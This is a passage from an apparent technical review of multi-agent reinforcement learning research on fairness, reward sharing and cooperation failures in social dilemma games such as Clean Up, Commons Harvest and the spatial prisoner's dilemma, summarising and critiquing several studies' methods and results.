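Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, keep the two goals apart until the moment of learning. Each agent calculates two gradients, which are the directions in which to change its policy to raise its own return and the group's average return. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it favours whichever return is currently lower. An agent that earns less than the group average uses

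$$g = g_{\text{own}} - \frac{g_{\text{own}}\cdot g_{\text{group}}}{\|g_{\text{group}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{group}}$$

This removes the part of its own gradient that would reduce the group's return. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the agent's gradient is (1, 0) and the group's is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict, and the formula gives (0.8, 0.4). A small step in that direction raises the agent's return and, to a first approximation, leaves the group's unchanged. An agent that earns more than average does the reverse, raising the group's return without lowering its own.

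Kim and Sycara tested four agents in a version of Clean Up where two always start near the apples and two near the waste. Agents trained only on the group's return earned about as much on average as those trained with the new method, but one of them monopolised the apples while another mostly cleaned. Their Gini coefficient was 0.56, compared with 0.22 for the new method. The worst-off agent also earned more under the new method than under any of the others. Inequity-averse agents did not learn to cooperate.

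A plain weighted sum of the two gradients, with no special treatment of conflicts, achieved a Gini coefficient of 0.27, so most of the improvement in equality came from combining the two goals. These results average only four training runs. The strong performance of agents trained on the group's return also suggests that the threefold gap in Xu's experiment is partly due to its short training and does not reflect a general advantage of logarithms.

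The method guarantees that a small enough update lowers neither return, and that the two returns become equal if conflicts keep recurring. Kim and Sycara concede that conflicts may stop in practice. The proof also applies to only one agent's update at a time, but all four agents change their policies during training, so the guarantee does not cover the moving target problem.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

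So far, a difference in reward has been a reasonable sign that an agent is contributing less. This no longer holds when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 5 years in total and the cooperator gets 3, so comparing only their sentences makes the defector look like the victim.

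Demir and colleagues tested such cases in a coin-collecting game and in Harvest, though not in Clean Up. In one Harvest experiment, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A related method rewards a target balance between an agent's own rewards and those of others. Under this method, the low earners seem to have fired their beams specifically at the high earners, which narrowed the gap.

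Their remedy is to measure each agent against its own record:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. In the prisoners' case, the same rescaling gives the defector 1 and the exploited cooperator 0. Penalties can also be heavier for agents with more influence on the environment. With these changes, both kinds of agent in Harvest remained active and fired at each other less. But an agent at its personal best scores 1 whether its earnings are low or high, so the method doesn't penalize the gap in opportunities itself.

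Demir and colleagues also dropped the assumption that agents always know everyone's scores. Each agent receives the scores of the agents it can see, and its neighbours pass on their latest estimates of the rest. Agents then need only local information, but they still have to reveal their own scores.

Inequity aversion needs careful tuning even among identical agents. In the donation game, raising the cost of cooperation from 1 to 2 raises the required β from 0.25 to 0.4. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that inequity aversion failed in a prisoner's dilemma both before and after they rescaled the rewards. In their alternative, neighbours report their rewards to each other and use the differences to adjust the rewards they learn from, with no weights to tune. They proved that this favours mutual cooperation in the prisoner's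 dilemma and that shifting or rescaling all rewards makes no difference. They did not prove that agents will learn to cooperate.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

All these methods need some information about other agents' rewards, which are rarely observable outside a simulation. Car manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent instead trains a model to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in formulas such as inequity aversion.

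An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget what an apple is worth, so each agent stores its own past rewards and continues to train the model on them. Comparing past rewards also has a flaw. An agent that has just cleaned the river appears worse off than one that has just eaten, although apples will soon grow for both. Each agent therefore adds to the comparison its critic's estimate of the return to expect from the other's position.

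Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five in Clean Up for five million steps and repeated each experiment with eight random seeds. Plain selfish agents rarely cleaned. The most productive group, altruists that saw the others' true rewards, collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member got none, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that combined inequity aversion with predicted rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

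Inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards did worse than those relying on predictions. With a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents with true rewards stopped eating, as the earlier calculation of the penalty for eating an apple would suggest, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one. These agents also lacked the look-ahead, which may account for much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that predicted rewards are better than true ones.

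The look-ahead is also fragile. Inequity aversion with the look-ahead collapsed when each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window, even though the reward predictions were as accurate as before. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation. Altruists that used the predictions to adjust their policy updates, without changing the reward itself, maintained their production.

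The guess is most accurate when all agents value the same things. In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The predictions about those two agents were wrong, but the group still divided its returns more evenly than groups with true rewards. The method also requires each agent to receive every other agent's observations and actions during training, which competing car manufacturers might be just as reluctant to share.

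### One program for all the agents

Agents with no concern for one another can also produce the most even division of work in Clean Up. In Gallego's experiments of May 2026, the program that controls all ten agents has access to the whole map and each agent's number, so it can assign them different jobs. In this version, each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1.

When the pipelines targeted efficiency, they assigned some agents to clean permanently. The group did well, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the programmer, the worst-off agent's average return was −211. When the pipelines targeted the worst-off agent's return instead, the programs used the rota mentioned earlier, with turns set by the agent's number and the time, and that return rose to 290. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from −196 to 179, but efficiency fell from 3.12 to 2.57, a much larger drop than with Gemini.

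Gallego also tested a game in which four agents share apples that regrow on a fixed timer. In that game, programs written for efficiency alone produced almost equal returns, because all the agents had the same task and none had to leave the apples to do work that earned no reward.

Gallego says this cooperation is "not an equilibrium under individual rationality". The search scores whole programs by how well the group does, so it doesn't measure what one agent would gain by skipping its turn. Suppose one use of the beam makes five more apples grow and the ten agents share them equally. The group gains 4 after subtracting the beam's penalty of 1, but the cleaner gets only half an apple and loses 0.5 overall. If the others carried on as before, a selfish agent that could rewrite its own part of the program would stop cleaning.

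This is not a problem if one owner controls all ten agents, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. If the agents have different owners, each owner needs a reason to follow the rota. One way to provide it is to have agents pass a fixed share of their rewards to one another, so that a cleaner receives more of the reward its work produces.

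## How much reward agents must share before the group does well

Reward exchange is an arrangement in which every agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, agent i ends up with

$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

At s = 1, agents share no reward. At s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal part of the group's total, so they all learn from the same reward. Sharing leaves the total unchanged.

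In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) defined the self-interest level s\* as the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that cooperates loses s after the exchange and gets back 3(1 − s) from its partner, so it does better by cooperating if s is below 3/4.

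The public goods game works the same way. Suppose each of n agents has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the multiplier is k. (Earlier, k was the size of the group.) Contributing changes the agent's own reward by k/n − 1 and every other agent's by k/n. After the exchange, the change is

$$s\left(\frac{k}{n}-1\right) + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,(n-1)\,\frac{k}{n} \;=\; \frac{k}{n} - s$$

The agent therefore contributes only if s, the share of its reward it keeps, is below k/n. With n = 4 and k = 1.6, the threshold is 0.4, so an agent that keeps half its reward loses 0.1 by contributing, while one that keeps 30% gains 0.1.

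Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. If the game multiplies the first half of each agent's contribution by 3 and the second half by 1.6, the four agents contribute half when s is between 0.4 and 0.75, and everything when s is below 0.4.

The self-interest level usually falls as the group grows. If a cooperator's benefit b is split equally among the n − 1 others, the level is b/(b + c(n − 1)), which for b = 3 and c = 1 gives 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven. Much of this fall reflects the fact that the reward given away is divided among more recipients. It is often clearer to ask how many times an agent counts its own reward for each time it counts another agent's:

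$$w = \frac{s\,(n-1)}{1-s}$$

At the threshold w is b/c, or 3 here, for a group of any size.

Dividing the shared reward equally among the other agents can make each agent give away more than necessary. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one particular neighbour, each agent need only share with the one whose cooperation it depends on. Willis and colleagues show that every agent in this example can then keep 3/4 of its own reward, however large the group.

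### Starting from selfish habits

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated the self-interest level by training agents, because nobody can write down the payoffs of every policy in a game like Commons Harvest. They used Commons Harvest and Clean Up with seven agents, and Externality Mushrooms with five. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimisation.

The researchers began with a single selfish agent and added other selfish agents one at a time. They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in nine steps, from w = 20 to w = 1, while the same agents kept learning. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. They repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

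The agents start with selfish policies to make the test harder. Agents that started near a cooperative attractor might stay there even if a selfish attractor also existed. If thoroughly selfish agents learn to cooperate, it is more likely that no selfish attractor remains.

To estimate s\*, Willis and colleagues first found the value of s with the highest average total reward. They then compared the other values with it, using a statistical test designed for several comparisons against one reference. Their estimate is the largest s whose total was not significantly worse than the best. They counted a total as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, meaning that a shortfall at least that large would occur less than 10% of the time if the two settings were equally good.

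### From four harvesters to five

Without reward sharing, agents in Commons Harvest sustained the orchard only when there were four or fewer of them. A single agent harvested the most, and groups of two, three and four kept the orchard productive in all five runs. With five, six or seven agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything and nothing grew back.

Suppose taking an apple reduces the group's later harvest by L apples, after discounting, and the loss falls equally on all n agents. By the same algebra as for the public good, an agent leaves the apple only if L exceeds s × n. For selfish agents, the loss must exceed 4 apples in a group of four and 5 in a group of five. Crowding probably contributed to the collapse too, since the extra agents harvested the same patches. In Clean Up, by contrast, Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of apples and pollution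 to the size of the group and saw no such collapse.

### The jump in Commons Harvest

The table gives the average total reward per episode over the five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, for the values of s near the threshold.

| Share kept (s) | Own apple counts as (w) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
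| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | 4,313 (504) |

The self-interest level is therefore at least 0.29 and below 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and at least 0.25 and below 0.29 in Clean Up. At the lower bounds, an agent can count its own apple about 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest, and about twice as much in Clean Up. Each agent still has to give away more than 70% of what it earns at these levels, which is a demanding requirement.

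In Commons Harvest, the total rises from 295 to 540 in one step, as s falls from 0.33 to 0.29. The incentive hardly changes. By the formula above, an agent leaves an apple if the damage exceeds 2.3 apples at s = 0.33, and 2.1 apples at s = 0.29. This small difference has a large effect because an empty patch never regrows, so slightly more restraint can save a whole patch for the rest of the episode.

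Runs also differed widely at s = 0.46, where the standard deviation is larger than the mean. This suggests that a few groups had recovered while the rest were still close to zero. By s = 0.29 all five groups had recovered. Since the agents kept training as s fell, some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more sharing.

The recovery is also far from the best possible result. Even when the seven agents shared all their reward, together they collected less than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that the agents would all have been better off if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh harvested for everyone.

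### A full-time cleaner

Recordings from one Clean Up run show that, before reward exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the beginning of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped apples from growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned all the time and ate nothing.

At s = 0.25, the cleaner would still receive an eighth of every apple the others ate. If the other six ate equal shares of the 4,613 apples in the table, the cleaner would end up with about 577 and each of them with about 673. In contrast, the poorest of the altruists trained by Mohamed and colleagues got nothing, because those agents learned from one another's rewards but never handed any over. The learning rule could receive the same number in both cases, but the difference would matter to the cleaner's owner, since the cleaner only gets a share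 of the apples if the others hand it over.

### Schelling diagrams

A self-interest level means little unless the game is a social dilemma. Researchers check this with a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. One line shows the reward for cooperating and the other shows the reward for defecting, each plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate. For the public goods game with n = 4 and k = 1.6, the two lines are as follows.

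| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for contributing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Reward for keeping | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

An agent always earns 0.6 more by keeping than by contributing, yet all four agents earn 1.6 each if everyone contributes and only 1.0 each if no one does. Each additional contributor raises the group's total by 0.6, from 4.0 with none to 6.4 with all four. The game therefore meets all three conditions for a social dilemma.

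In a Markov game, the researcher must first decide which policies count as cooperation. Willis and colleagues took agents trained at s\* as cooperators and selfish agents as defectors, mixed them in every proportion, and averaged the rewards over 225 episodes for each mixture. In Commons Harvest, the defectors typically ate the last apple of a patch. An agent got more reward by defecting whatever the others did, and every additional cooperator raised the group's total. The same pattern held in Clean Up. Even the defectors cleaned there, but the cooperators started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. The total jumped when a second cooperator was added, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

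People face the same conflict between individual and group reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) includes a Schelling diagram built from human play in Clean Up. Within a group, players who contributed less earned more, but groups that contributed more ate more apples.

### Why Externality Mushrooms failed the test

Externality Mushrooms looks like a public goods problem. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. When an agent eats a mushroom, more of that kind grow.

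Reward exchange did not help here, and the total reward declined slightly as agents shared more. This may be because, in the Schelling diagram, the total was highest with one defector, so adding the last cooperator lowered it. Agents also generally earned more by cooperating than by defecting.

Regrowth explains this. Eating a green mushroom gives an agent only 0.4 immediately, while eating a red one gives it 1. But each new green mushroom gives every agent 0.4 no matter who eats it, whereas a new red one gives each agent 0.2 on average if all five are equally likely to find it. If eating one mushroom leads to more than three others of its kind being eaten later, even a selfish agent does better by choosing green (ignoring the discount on future rewards).

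Selfish agents that started training in the full group of five did poorly mostly because of a credit assignment problem rather than a conflict of interest. They didn't learn to eat green mushrooms because the benefit arrives many steps later and through other agents' meals. They ate almost nothing but red and earned little. Agents that started alone did learn to eat green, since a lone agent immediately receives a reward of 2 for each green mushroom, and they kept doing so as the group grew.

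Whether a game counts as a social dilemma depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues include a mushroom game among the social dilemmas in SocialJax, and their definition doesn't require every additional cooperator to raise the total reward. Willis and colleagues defend that stricter condition with a three-player game about taxes, in which the government wastes money if everyone pays. The total is highest when two players pay and one evades. Equal reward exchange can't resolve this game because the players also have to coordinate on who evades, and treating all three alike gives them no way to do that.

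### Why sharing everything can do worse

Agents that share all their reward often do worse than agents that share less, even though full sharing removes the conflict between them and should in principle let them do at least as well. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups that had no selfish habits to overcome, s\* gave the best results in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, ahead of full sharing. They suggest that an agent learns more easily when its own actions noticeably affect its reward.

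*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) had found the same thing in Clean Up with six agents and eight seeds. Each agent learned from a weighted mix of its own reward, the average reward of its two-agent team, and the average reward of the whole group. Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group average earned 33% more than agents that learned only from the group average. Under the 0.2 and 0.8 weights, an apple that an agent collects counts 2.5 times as much for that agent as an apple collected by another, which is equivalent to reward exchange at s = 1/3.

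The two groups divided the work differently. Under full sharing, four agents usually cleaned and two picked apples, although two cleaners would have been enough. The surplus cleaners received a sixth of the reward for each apple whether they or the pickers ate it, so they had little incentive to pick. With some weight on their own reward, two of them learned to pick. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a similar pattern, in which some agents under shared rewards stop attending to their own task and do all the work for the group.

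Sharing reward with a single teammate also worked well. Four of the five best settings that Radke and colleagues tried put most of the weight on the two-agent team's reward, and two of those four put none on the whole group's. Typically, two of the three teams then split into a cleaner and a picker. An agent may therefore not need a share of the whole group's reward if it has a large share of the right partner's.

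### What five runs can establish

The Commons Harvest estimate is fairly secure, because the difference between 0.33 and 0.29 is large and has a p-value of 0.01. In Clean Up, the p-value for s = 0.29 is 0.06, so Willis and colleagues reject that value only because they set the threshold at 0.1. At the more common threshold of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same self-interest level as Commons Harvest. The data therefore don't show that one game needs more sharing than the other.

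The estimates also depend on where the agents start. In groups that started without selfish habits, a share slightly above s\* also led to cooperation, but more slowly. So s\* is better read as the amount of sharing that gets a selfish group to cooperate than as the minimum with which agents can learn to cooperate. The smaller models showed the same hysteresis, in which preventing a collapse can take less than reversing one. A different learning algorithm might also change the estimates, and Willis and colleagues say that more seeds or more training could change them slightly.

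### Who would enforce the exchange?

In a simulation, the program carries out the transfers. Agents with different owners would need some other guarantee, because each can gain by withholding its share. If two agents in the donation game agree to keep 70% of their rewards and both cooperate, each earns 2. If one then refuses to hand over its 30%, it ends up with 2.6 and its partner with 1.4. Without enforcement, handing over the share lowers an agent's own reward to benefit its partner, just as cooperating in the game does.

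Willis and colleagues leave the mechanism open and list several candidates. Reputation may be enough where agents meet often. Companies and people can sign legal contracts, and a smart contract (a program that makes the payment automatically) needs no court. Artificial agents might also submit programs that inspect one another before they act. All of these need a currency that every party values equally. The 2025 study proposes that fishing nations exchange part of their fishing profits. The nations would presumably also have to agree on how large those profits were.

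An agent must also be willing to sign the contract. One that expects the others to cooperate anyway has no reason to give away any of its reward. High earners may object too. In one example from the 2023 paper, a player whose rewards are three times its partner's ends up with the same amount as its partner after the transfers that secure cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, has each agent propose a contract and then holds a vote to settle the terms, though a vote can't enforce them.

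### Learned mixtures and voluntary gifts

The self-interest level, s\*, measures how much sharing would repair the harm that selfishness does to a group. Before it was introduced, researchers more often measured the harm itself, using the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of four drivers who split evenly between two routes and each take 65 minutes. When a new shortcut opens, all four use it, and each then takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

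In D3C, agents look for a good mixture of rewards while they learn. Each begins with 99% of the weight on its own reward. It occasionally tries a small random change in how it shares, and if its results get worse, it moves the other way. Drivers using D3C came close to the best possible average time. In Clean Up, agents trained on the group's total reward always split into three eaters and two cleaners, but D3C agents took turns and all earned something. Willis and colleagues object that D3C is also designed to keep transfers small, so it can stop short of the best outcome for the group, as it did in some of the original D3C experiments.

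Agents can share reward through gifts without any agreement. Gemp and colleagues describe earlier work by Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup, who gave agents in a harvesting game an extra action that sends a reward of 1 to another agent. The giver loses the same amount in one version and nothing in others. Gemp and colleagues complain that several other methods create extra reward for gifts with no explanation of where it comes from.

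A selfish agent has no reason to give away reward unless doing so changes what the recipient does. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied coordination games, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium but a risky one. Letting agents give away some of their reward enlarged the cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction, so selfish learners reached it more often.

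## Groups that fail although cooperation would pay every member

In Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues found selfish agents that kept eating red mushrooms although green ones would have given each of them more reward. This is a learning failure because an agent could get more reward by acting differently, given what the others do, but its learning rule doesn't find the better policy. In an incentive failure, the learning rule finds each agent's best reply to the others, but those replies harm the group. The Stag Hunt is an intermediate case, because each defector is already making its best reply, but every agent would get more reward in the cooperative equilibrium.

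Two experiments published in 2026 report learning failures. The evidence is strong for a task with one key and two doors, and weaker for a large population that shares one neural network.

### One key for two doors

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study hidden gifts, which are acts that help another agent without that agent seeing them, such as a neighbour leaving a parking space free. They call their task Manitokan, after a practice of Plains Indigenous peoples in North America, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

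Two agents move around a 4 × 4 grid that contains one key and a door for each agent. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. It earns 0.5 for opening its own door. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent earns a further 1.0 and the episode ends. The first agent to use the key must therefore drop it afterwards. When the second agent picks up the key, it can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet.

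The task is not a social dilemma, because an agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, dropping the key is worth 0.99³⁰ × 1.0, or about 0.74, if the partner opens the other door 30 steps later, while keeping it is worth nothing. The partner also has a reason to use the key, since opening its door gives it a reward of 0.5.

Credit assignment is hard because the reward for dropping the key comes late and depends on what the partner has learned. Suppose that early in training the partner finds the key and opens its door in only 10% of cases. Dropping the key after use then adds about 0.07 to the agent's expected reward, while dropping it too early can lose the agent its own reward of 0.5. Until the agent learns to distinguish the two situations, dropping the key raises its expected reward only if at least 87% of its drops come after its door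 is open. If the partner always succeeded, 40% would be enough, but by the time the partner is that reliable, the agent may have stopped dropping the key altogether. Neither agent then receives the larger reward or can learn from it.

### Nine algorithms, all worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms for 10,000 episodes, with ten runs of each and 32 copies of the game in parallel. All the agents could remember earlier observations. Agents that acted at random seldom opened both doors, and every algorithm ended up doing so even less often.

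| Algorithm | How it learns | What the agents ended up doing |
|---|---|---|
| **VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAVEN** | combine the agents' value estimates into one for the team | held the key or avoided it, and never dropped it |
| **COMA** | compares each action with the agent's alternatives, using a shared critic | dropped the key occasionally, but earned little |
| **MAPPO, SAF** | proximal policy optimisation with a shared critic | opened their own doors, almost never dropped the key |
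| **IPPO** | proximal policy optimisation, each agent separately | opened their own doors; one agent dropped the key more as the other did so less |
| **Plain policy gradient** | actor-critic learning without limits on the size of an update | dropped the key at a low rate, with some joint successes |

The hidden gift may not explain all of these failures. In a test with one agent, one key and one door, a deep Q-learner never got above 50% success, and the first group of algorithms in the table also relies on Q-learning. MAPPO and IPPO provide clearer evidence, because their agents learned to open their own doors and only failed to pass on the key.

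Several of these algorithms are standard choices for cooperative tasks, but success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence that an algorithm can cope with hidden events. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found that agents without memory did as well as agents with memory in more than half of the benchmark scenarios they examined.

### Remembering one's own last action

Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no real difference. When each agent's last action was added to its observation, plain policy gradient agents succeeded far more often than random ones, though their success varied widely, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. Agents that saw their last eight actions in order did about as well as those that saw only the last one, but when Malenfant and Richards shuffled those eight, success fell almost to zero.

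The rewards were the same with and without this extra information, so a lack of incentive cannot explain the original failure. Agents that received only the shared reward, and so had no possible conflict of interest, succeeded much less often than agents that received both rewards, which supports the same conclusion. The small reward for an agent's own door apparently helps it learn what the key is for. An extra reward for dropping the key at the right moment sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to it led the agents to avoid the key altogether.

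### A correction for the partner's learning

Malenfant and Richards trace the remaining instability to the larger reward. An agent can collect it only if its partner acts suitably, and the partner's policy keeps changing. They split the agent's expected return into an individual part and a collective part, J = J_d + J_c, where J_c is the expected value of γᵀr_c, r_c is the collective reward and T is the last step. They then add a term to the usual policy update:

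$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(o_i,a_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;+\; \Psi\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j} J_c\,\big], \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_i]}$$

The first term is the usual update, in which Q is the estimated value of action a given observation o. The second term measures how the effect of one agent's parameters on the collective reward changes with the other agent's parameters. The factor Ψ scales the second term by how certain the agent is of its final action.

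Calculating this term requires access to the partner's policy. Malenfant and Richards reasoned that the best policy is the same for both agents, so they also tested a "self-correction" in which each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's. The agent makes an additional, rescaled update based on the collective reward alone, which requires it to distinguish the collective part of its reward from the rest.

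Plain policy gradient agents reached a fairly high success rate even without a correction when the last action was included and training was extended to 26,000 episodes. The main benefit of self-correction was that its success rate varied least. The version that uses the partner's policy was somewhat steadier than no correction, and an entropy bonus made little difference. LOLA, an older method in which each agent anticipates how its partner will learn, reached a similar typical success rate but fluctuated more.

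The experiments support the correction better than the derivation does. The derivation treats the expected log-probability in Ψ as the policy's entropy, although the two have opposite signs, and it assumes that the episode has already succeeded. The term does affect behaviour, because reversing its sign made the agents compete for the key and stop dropping it. The comparisons do not include an agent that simply gives the collective reward more weight, so it is unclear how much the correction's exact form matters.

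### One network for 900 agents

Parameter sharing means that all agents use the same neural network. Each agent still acts on its own observations, but every agent's experience trains that network. A group of 900 agents gathers 900 experiences per step, so large simulations need much less computation.

According to Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this arrangement can also undermine cooperation. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. They describe full cooperation in this environment as stable and as the outcome that pays best. Each agent observed only its own last action and those of its neighbours. The shared network learned by deep Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and agents chose between cooperation (C) and defection (D) with probability

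$$P(C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_C - Q_D)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls exploration. It started higher in runs with stronger exploration and fell during training. Weng and Lee then switched learning off, set τ to 0.10 and measured cooperation over 5,000 steps, averaging 30 runs per setting.

Cooperation declined smoothly as exploration during training increased and as the payoffs became harsher for cooperators. The gap between the values of cooperating (Q_C) and defecting (Q_D) shrank towards zero. At τ = 0.10, an agent picks the action with the higher value 73% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 52% of the time when it is 0.01.

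### How a shared value becomes blurred

Five past actions allow 32 different observations, so the network has to learn only 64 values, and its 96 hidden units should be plenty. Learning is difficult because agents in different situations can have the same observation. Four cooperating neighbours may be part of a lasting cooperative cluster, or they may be defectors that happened to explore at the same time. If everyone acted at random, an agent would see four cooperating neighbours one time in sixteen.

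Suppose that cooperating earns 2 more than defecting in a lasting cluster, and 1 less after a chance event. If a share p of the experiences with this observation come from clusters, the network learns an average advantage for cooperation of

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

The advantage of cooperating is 0.8 at p = 0.6 and 0.2 at p = 0.4. Once p falls below one third, the network favours defection for every agent with that observation, including those in clusters where cooperation yields more reward. More exploration produces more chance events and lowers p. The resulting defections break up clusters, which lowers p further and can keep cooperation low.

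### What the controls rule out

| What Weng and Lee changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Network size, stored experience, discount factor, optimiser, loss function** | cooperation still declined with exploration |
| **Number of agents (900, 1,600 or 2,500)** | almost the same decline |
| **Who interacts with whom** | same decline in three layouts; low cooperation throughout in a fourth, with long-range links |
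| **Exploration level and training progress added to the observation** | no decline, and a slight rise |
| **Ten separate networks, each for 90 agents** | much less cooperation overall, but some recovery in tolerance for harsh payoffs under strong exploration |

The value estimates also stayed within a normal range, so learning had not simply broken down. The added observations are the best evidence of a learning failure, because with them the same network with the same payoffs no longer lost cooperation as exploration increased. Both observations have the same value for every agent at a given step, so they help the network distinguish early from late experience, but not one agent's surroundings from another's. This suggests that much of the blurring comes from changes over time, which could also affect agents with separate networks.

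The evidence that parameter sharing itself causes the collapse is weaker. Weng and Lee state that the collapse disappears without sharing, but in the comparison they report, 90 agents still share each network. Those groups cooperated so little that Weng and Lee lowered their criterion for sustained cooperation from 55% to 15%. A run with a separate network for each of the 900 agents would test the claim directly.

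Some evidence from other settings suggests that sharing a policy can hurt performance. In *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a single policy did worse as a task gained more distinct phases, even with a clock in its observation, whereas separate policies for the phases did not. Larger networks did not close the gap. But that experiment concerns the phases of a task, not conflicts between agents. In the door-and-key task, the policy gradient agents that succeeded are listed as using a joint policy network, while the IPPO agents had separate networks and failed.

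A shared network can also make agents behave differently if its input identifies the agent it is controlling. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an identifying label to each agent's observation so that agents can take on different roles. Weng and Lee did not test this remedy.

### Exploration can change the incentives

Weng and Lee also argue that incentives cannot explain the collapse, since cooperation fell with exploration even when the payoffs were fixed. But an agent's incentives also depend on how its neighbours behave, which exploration changes.

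Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two agents that share one Q-table and see both agents' last moves can go from constant defection to cooperation if exploration is rare and their initial estimates are suitably optimistic. The agents learn to cooperate after a round in which both made the same move, and to defect otherwise. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, defecting once against this policy gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperation is stable if the discount factor γ exceeds 1/2.

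If both agents act at random, a defection doesn't affect the partner's next move, so it still gains 1 but no longer leads to the loss of 2. Constant defection is then the only best reply. Strong exploration therefore makes defection the better choice in a game where cooperation could otherwise last, without changing the payoff table. Something similar may have happened during training on Weng and Lee's grid.

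### Why exploration helps in one study and harms in another

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* found that moderate exploration removed the defecting attractor. The set-ups differ in several ways.

| Study | Policies | What agents observe | Effect of exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics*** | separate | full state | moderate helps, too much harms |
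| **Weng and Lee** | one for 900 agents | five recent actions | more is worse |
| **Bertrand and colleagues** | one for two agents | both last moves | cooperation can last if exploration is rare |

Partial observation is the best-tested explanation for the disagreement, because adding information stopped the decline on the grid. Sharing alone cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Bertrand's two agents share everything and can still learn to cooperate.

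The payoffs may matter as much. In the two-state game, exploration leads defectors to cooperate only if cooperating with a partner that acts at random already earns more than defecting. On the grid, cooperating with such a partner may not earn more, whatever the network architecture. Cooperation also need not rise or fall steadily with exploration. In another spatial prisoner's dilemma, *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) found cooperation most vulnerable at intermediate exploration rates.

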